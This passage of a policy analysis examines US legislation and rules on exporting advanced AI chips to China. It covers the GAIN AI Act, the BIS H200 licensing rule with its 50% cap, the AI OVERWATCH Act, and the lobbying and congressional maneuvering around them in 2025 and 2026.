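Brookings objected that the rule's effect on bargaining would push down the price of American chips. A Chinese company would have less reason to negotiate seriously if an American buyer could take over the deal at the last minute, and a public notice of each sale would give foreign chipmakers useful information. By the time Brookings published this critique in December 2025, the November bill had reduced the information problem by cutting back what sellers must publish, though rivals would still have learned that a sale was coming.

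The right of first refusal is harder to dismiss. In a shortage, a seller whose Chinese customer withdraws can sell to an American who is already waiting. When demand is weak, the seller may have to cut the price or lose the sale, so sellers would bear most of the cost when American buyers least needed protection. Those who backed the act on security grounds would have welcomed the Chinese buyer's withdrawal in either case.

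Brookings says that donations from Amazon and Microsoft did not influence the article. Both companies develop their own AI chips, but they also buy Nvidia's chips in huge numbers and could have used the right of first refusal themselves. The CSIS critique, by the trade lawyer Thomas Howell, has no funding statement.

Howell's own objection was that the act would reach older chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. CSIS says these chips pose no threat to national security and are "not otherwise restricted for Chinese users". The claim about restrictions was out of date for the H20, which had needed a licence since the spring. The claim about national security is only half right. The H20 has about a fifth of the processing power of Huawei's 910C but roughly 25% more memory bandwidth, so it is a poor chip for training but better than the 910C for much inference. Still, a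 company has a fair complaint when it designs a product to meet a legal limit and Congress then changes the limit.

### The comparison with the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 NVIDIA attacked the AI Diffusion Rule for controlling technology worldwide, including chips found in ordinary gaming computers. It made a similar complaint about the GAIN AI Act, which it said would "restrict competition worldwide in any industry that uses mainstream computing chips" (quoted in Reason's *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security*). Howell wrote that the act would bring back key features of the rule.

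| Destination | AI Diffusion Rule | SA 3714 | November 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close partners | 18 countries exempt from licensing | No licence under the act | No licence under the act |
| Most other countries | Cap on imported computing power | Licence, but no cap | No new licence, except for companies from countries of concern |
| China | Presumption of denial | Licence, if Americans have been served first | Licence, if Americans have been served first |

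Nvidia's criticism of the September text had some merit, because that version had a broad licence requirement and covered some gaming cards, but the November bill dropped both provisions. Neither version included the Diffusion Rule's central feature, a cap on how much computing power a country could import. The act was also more permissive towards China than the rule, at least on paper, because it imposed no presumption of denial on a seller with no American backlog.

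The November bill still resembled the Diffusion Rule in one way. Howell mentions that the rule was meant to keep at least half of a certain capacity for domestic use, and the bill would have stopped a "trusted" American cloud company from putting most of its computing power abroad. But that condition would have applied only to companies that wanted the bill's licensing exemption.

The Trump administration withdrew the Diffusion Rule and opposed the GAIN AI Act, but later moved some way towards worldwide licensing. In November 2026 BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also began requiring licences for chips in data centres that provide significant computing power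 to Chinese companies. These requirements are closer in geographical reach to SA 3714 than to the November bill that replaced it.

### Protectionism and "America First"

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued that the act was protectionism presented as national security, and Americans for Prosperity's *GAIN or Lose act?* said the same in almost those words. It would have been an unusual kind of protectionism, because it would have burdened Nvidia and AMD for their American customers' benefit, whereas a tariff protects American producers at American buyers' expense. Reason also called the act a price control, which is wrong because an American using the right of first refusal had to match the foreign price. But the critics are largely right about the tests of American demand. The act's security benefit comes mainly from its restriction on China, while the tests serve American buyers and, as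 the ten-to-one example shows, add little to security.

A chipmaker that can sell everything it makes loses little revenue when one market closes. Nvidia's total revenue roughly doubled in the year to October 2026, with very little of it coming from China. The loss would be much larger in a glut, and McGuire notes that China brought in 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue before the export controls. James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform predicted in *Why the GAIN Act Is a Net Loss for U.S. Technology* (2025) that revenues would be "decimate[d]" by confining companies to American buyers, which the act would not have done.

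Both sides said they were putting America first. Banks called the amendment "America first in action", meaning that American companies and researchers should come before Chinese ones. The White House wanted the world to run on American technology. Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* recounts that Trump had signed an order in July 2025 to promote exports of the "American AI technology stack", the chips, models and software that work together. An extract from Erwin's article on Digital Liberty draws too stark a choice between keeping technology from China and dominating the global market, since Nvidia could dominate most other markets while selling China nothing.

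Banks's version of "America First" only makes a practical difference when chips are scarce. The White House's version works best when there are enough for every market, as Kratsios believed there were in July 2025, but by late 2026 there were not. A chip sent to Beijing could then mean one fewer for Jakarta or São Paulo, where Sacks worried that customers would choose Huawei. So in a shortage, the White House's own goal was a reason to serve other foreign buyers, as well as Americans, before China. If supply caught up, Banks's rule would allow the Chinese sales, and the two sides would disagree about little except the paperwork. Only people who had never wanted China to have the chips at all would still object.

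## What Congress did with the bill and where its supply test went

Banks and Moolenaar filed the GAIN AI Act on 2 September 2025, each as an amendment to his own chamber's version of the defence bill. The House passed its version that month without the amendment. In the Senate, the text went into the manager's package, a bundle of amendments that senators add to a bill together. These amendments are meant to be uncontroversial, but Nvidia was already attacking the proposal in public. On 9 October the Senate passed the whole defence bill by 77 votes to 20, as Washington Technology reported. Senators never voted on GAIN by itself, so the result is weak evidence of how many would have backed it alone.

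The stand-alone bill followed in November. Its sponsors besides Banks were the Republicans Tom Cotton and Dave McCormick and the Democrats Warren, Chuck Schumer and Chris Coons, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Sen. Banks 'Very Suspicious' Of Nvidia Opposition*. But the outcome depended on talks to merge the House and Senate defence bills, and by early December GAIN was losing there. Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* reported that two people familiar with the talks did not expect it in the final version. President Trump signed the merged defence bill, without GAIN, on 18 December.

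GAIN's stronger opponents explain this result better than the House's omission does. The House also left out the FIGHT China Act, a bill to restrict American investment in Chinese technology that the Senate had included, but one of the same people was "pretty optimistic and confident" that it would survive.

### The lobbying in 2025

Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill, and Sacks argued against it from inside the White House. Americans for Responsible Innovation and American Compass campaigned for it. Nextgov/FCW also lists Microsoft, a large buyer of Nvidia's chips, as a supporter.

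In its public campaign, Nvidia blamed the bill on AI "doomers", people who expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. The label fitted few of the bill's backers. The former security officials who wrote to Congress were worried about China, American Compass was worried about American industry, and a large cloud company was concerned about its own chip orders.

On 3 December 2025 Huang met Trump and, separately, Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee behind closed doors, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune (2025). During the visit he told reporters that GAIN would harm the United States. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, skipped the committee meeting and said he did not consider Huang an "objective, credible source" on chip sales to China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans*. Warren complained that Huang was lobbying Republicans in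 secret, and later accused him of lobbying to kill the bill, in a statement published by the Senate Banking Committee.

The public record shows that Sacks and Nvidia opposed the bill and that the two meetings took place, but not what Trump or his staff asked congressional leaders to do. A year later الاقتصادية's *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026), an article in a Saudi business newspaper, described a lobbying campaign led by Nvidia "with White House backing" that got GAIN removed. That is plausible because Sacks had argued openly against the bill, but the article names nobody who took part. Nextgov/FCW's sources said that GAIN was on its way out but did not say who had pushed for its removal.

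### The H200 rule

On 8 December, ten days before signing the defence act, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's final rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), put this into effect on 15 January 2026. Until then, applications to send such chips to China faced a presumption of denial. The rule moved them to case-by-case review if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, and if the applicant files a long certification. The H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, qualifies easily, but Blackwell does not.

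Three of the certifications concern American supply:

- The exports will not delay any existing or new order from a customer in the United States, for use there, for any of the applicant's "advanced-node integrated circuits", taking normal lead times into account.
- Making the chips for China will not divert foundry capacity anywhere in the world that would otherwise produce similar or more advanced chips for American users.
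- The total processing performance of the product exported to China and Macau will be no more than 50% of the total shipped to customers in the United States for use there.

The other conditions deal with security. The applicant has to rule out military users, describe how the buyer will control remote access, and list any remote users linked to China, Russia or six other places. Every shipment must have a sample tested in the United States by an independent American laboratory. The easier review applies only to exports from the United States, while shipments to China from anywhere else still face a presumption of denial. An H200 made in Taiwan therefore has to be shipped to the United States for testing before it can go to China under the easier review.

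### How the 50% cap works

The cap counts every American delivery since the product first went on sale. Suppose a company ships American customers 600,000 chips of one model in the model's first year, 300,000 in its second and 100,000 in its third. The American total is 1 million, so the cap for China is half of that, or 500,000. If China bought none before the third year, the company could ship all 500,000 that year, five times as many as Americans received. A cap based on the third year alone would allow 50,000.

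Because the cap compares chips of the same model, adding up their processing performance gives the same result as counting them. The ceiling rises by one chip for every two more sold to Americans. It stops rising once American buyers move to a newer generation, but it doesn't fall, so a seller can still sell the remaining allowance to China long afterward. The cap is therefore a weak guarantee that Americans are served first in any given year, and works better as a limit on the total number of chips of each model that China can buy.

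The limit would require American customers to have received at least 2 million H200s before the ten approved Chinese buyers could each take their reported allowance of 100,000. The roughly 600,000 H200s reported to be waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 would alone require American customers to have received 1.2 million.

The cap also works against chips made specially for China, because a chip that no American has bought has a ceiling of zero. Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers, so unless it had also sold a good number in the United States, the H20 would be harder to export under this rule than the much more powerful H200. The rule's summary explicitly limits the new policy to chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. That makes sense if the aim is to stop companies designing chips around the export thresholds, but it pushes legal exports towards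 more powerful chips.

### What survived from GAIN

In March 2026 Banks said that the Commerce Department had "incorporated much of GAIN AI" into the rule and that Congress now needed to make it law (Office of Sen. Banks, 2026). The comparison below uses the September 2025 amendment, except where the November bill differed in a relevant way.

| Question | GAIN AI Act | H200 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Do Americans learn of the sale in advance? | Yes, by a notice at least 15 business days before | No |
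| Can an American take over the deal? | Yes, on matching terms | No |
| Does an existing American backlog block the sale? | Yes, if it is for a comparable chip | Only if the sale would delay those orders |
| Is there a test of production capacity? | Yes | Yes, for foundry capacity |
| May the Chinese buyer get a better price? | No | The rule has no price condition |
| Is there a cap on quantity? | No | 50% of American deliveries of the same product |
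| What if the certification is missing? | BIS must refuse | Presumption of denial |

Banks is right about the capacity test, which passed into the rule nearly intact, and about the general idea that a seller should have to prove something about American supply before it ships to China. But the rule dropped everything an American buyer could have used. A start-up waiting for chips would not hear about a planned sale, could not claim any of the lot, and might never discover that a seller had certified that the start-up's order was unaffected. Buyers could have revealed unmet demand under GAIN by answering the notice, whereas under the rule BIS has to find it in data the seller supplies, though the agency says it will "routinely confirm" the relevant parts.

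The change to the backlog test matters most for how many chips go to China. GAIN's test was whether Americans were waiting for chips, while the rule's test is whether the Chinese sale would make them wait longer. This makes unsold stock easier to export, because selling chips that no American wants doesn't delay any American order. The rule is also stricter in one respect, because it protects orders for any of the seller's advanced chips and not only comparable ones. A delay to a Blackwell order counts even if the chip going to China is an H200.

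The rule's weakness is that tracing a delay to its cause is much harder than counting a backlog. In autumn 2026 Nvidia was selling licensed Hopper chips to China while telling investors that it could not meet demand. The rule's wording allows both, provided the chips sold to China used no wafers, memory or packaging that would otherwise have gone into American customers' orders. Outsiders cannot check this because licence applications are confidential.

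The capacity certification mentions only foundries such as TSMC, not memory companies, although memory was the input that most worried Nvidia's finance chief. The no-delay certification should still cover a memory shortage, since it applies to delay from any cause. But a seller would have to estimate what its memory suppliers could have delivered without the Chinese order, and BIS would have to decide whether to believe that estimate.

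BIS issued the rule without asking for public comment and can rewrite or withdraw it the same way, which is why Banks wanted a statute. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s, even though the law had not changed.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

By the time Banks called for a statute, the House was already considering a different bill, the *AI OVERWATCH Act*, whose full title refers to verified exports and "Weaponizable Advanced Technology". The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026. Banks introduced a Senate version, *S. 4456*, on 30 April 2026 with Warren, Cotton and three other senators.

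Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to refuse every licence to sell the most powerful chips, which the bill calls restricted, to a country of concern, even if no American buyer was waiting for them. The department could still approve sales of less powerful chips, but only after making certifications and giving Congress 30 days' notice. PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, says the notice period would be 60 days for applications submitted between 10 July and 7 September, when members are often away from Washington. It also says that existing licences for countries of concern would end when the bill became law, and that Commerce would have to refuse new ones until two weeks after Congress received a document called the American AI Victory Strategy.

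OVERWATCH puts GAIN's supply test in the second group and changes who certifies that it is met. Under GAIN and the H200 rule, the exporter certifies that American customers will not suffer. Under OVERWATCH, the Commerce Department does, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. The exporter knows its own order book but profits from the sale. Commerce doesn't profit, but it would still need the exporter's figures, and officials serving a president who favours the sale might not examine them closely. By November 2026, a growing number of lawmakers were criticising Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over the department's supervision of Nvidia's exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

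The notice to Congress is supposed to make up for this. Faisal describes it as a window in which Congress could block a licence, but a legally binding block would normally require both chambers to pass a measure that the president could veto. The 30 days are more useful for publicity. A certification that American supply was ample would look bad beside an earnings call in which the seller said supply was short, and members of Congress would have both before the chips left.

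OVERWATCH also keeps GAIN's idea of a faster route for trusted American companies exporting to allies. It leaves out the sale notice and the right of first refusal, as BIS had done. OVERWATCH is closer than GAIN to what the security camp wanted in 2025, because its ban on the best chips would not lapse when supply caught up. The ban could still lapse later, since it is due to last at least 18 months, after which Congress or the administration would have to decide again.

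### A second attempt through the defence bill

In July, Banks got OVERWATCH into the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027, WBIW reported in *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The defence bill also includes the related Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track exported chips or monitor their inventories, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment for China. Beijing objected that the measures threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

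This was the same kind of bill that had carried GAIN in 2025, and the same thing could have happened to it. The politics changed in November, when Huang resigned for 11 days over his relationship with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspected of spying for China. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that the government suspected of helping China get restricted chips. Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters on 12 November that he saw a "developing consensus" in Congress for limiting chip exports to China.

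The White House also had less to object to in OVERWATCH than in GAIN. Trump had said repeatedly that China should not have Blackwell or the newer Vera Rubin chips, so OVERWATCH's central ban would write his existing policy into law. GAIN had threatened sales that he had just approved. OVERWATCH still threatens some of those sales, through its certifications and the end of existing licences, but Nvidia had stopped making them by December 2026.

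Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for the chip bills on 3 December, according to a Politico item quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). People familiar with the talks told الاقتصادية that his was the last approval the sponsors needed, that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills, and that negotiators had changed them only slightly. Congress still had to pass the defence bill. Two days later, Banks urged the Senate to pass it at a defence forum in California, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). He said more than 60% of Americans opposed sending China the highest-end chips. In the survey released for the forum, 57% supported strict limits on such sales and 36% opposed them.

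### Huang's answer to Banks

Scott gave his approval shortly before opening a hearing on export controls with Huang as the only witness. Most of the questions were about smuggling and Megaspeed, but Huang's written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), included a point that GAIN's sponsors could have made. He wrote that America should always be first to get the best chips and should have "more of them than any other country".

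Banks asked why, in that case, Nvidia had fought his bill. He said the company had "spent $5 million dollars, hired dozens of lobbyists in this town" to oppose it, "and now you're saying you're for it?" He reminded Huang that he had called the bill harmful to the United States. Huang replied that he did not remember saying so and did not know the bill's details.

Huang had not quite endorsed GAIN, though. His principle covers the most advanced chips, and Nvidia could honour it by selling Blackwell to Americans while sending H200s to China. GAIN would have blocked the H200s too if an American order for a comparable chip was late. His second condition, that America should have more chips than any other country, is closer to the 50% cap in the H200 rule, which Nvidia had already accepted. Banks had reason to be annoyed that Huang was using his slogan after lobbying against the bill, but Huang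 supported giving Americans the newest generation first, and the 2025 dispute had been about who waits for older chips.

Warren's emphasis had changed too. When the Senate passed GAIN in October 2025, she said it would keep American customers, including small businesses, from having to "wait in line behind China's tech giants". Shortly before Huang appeared at the 2026 hearing, she described the new bills as a way to keep chips and chipmaking tools out of China and to track chips sent anywhere else. She did not mention American customers having to wait in that summary. Her opening statement in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) begins with the danger of the Chinese military using American AI technology.
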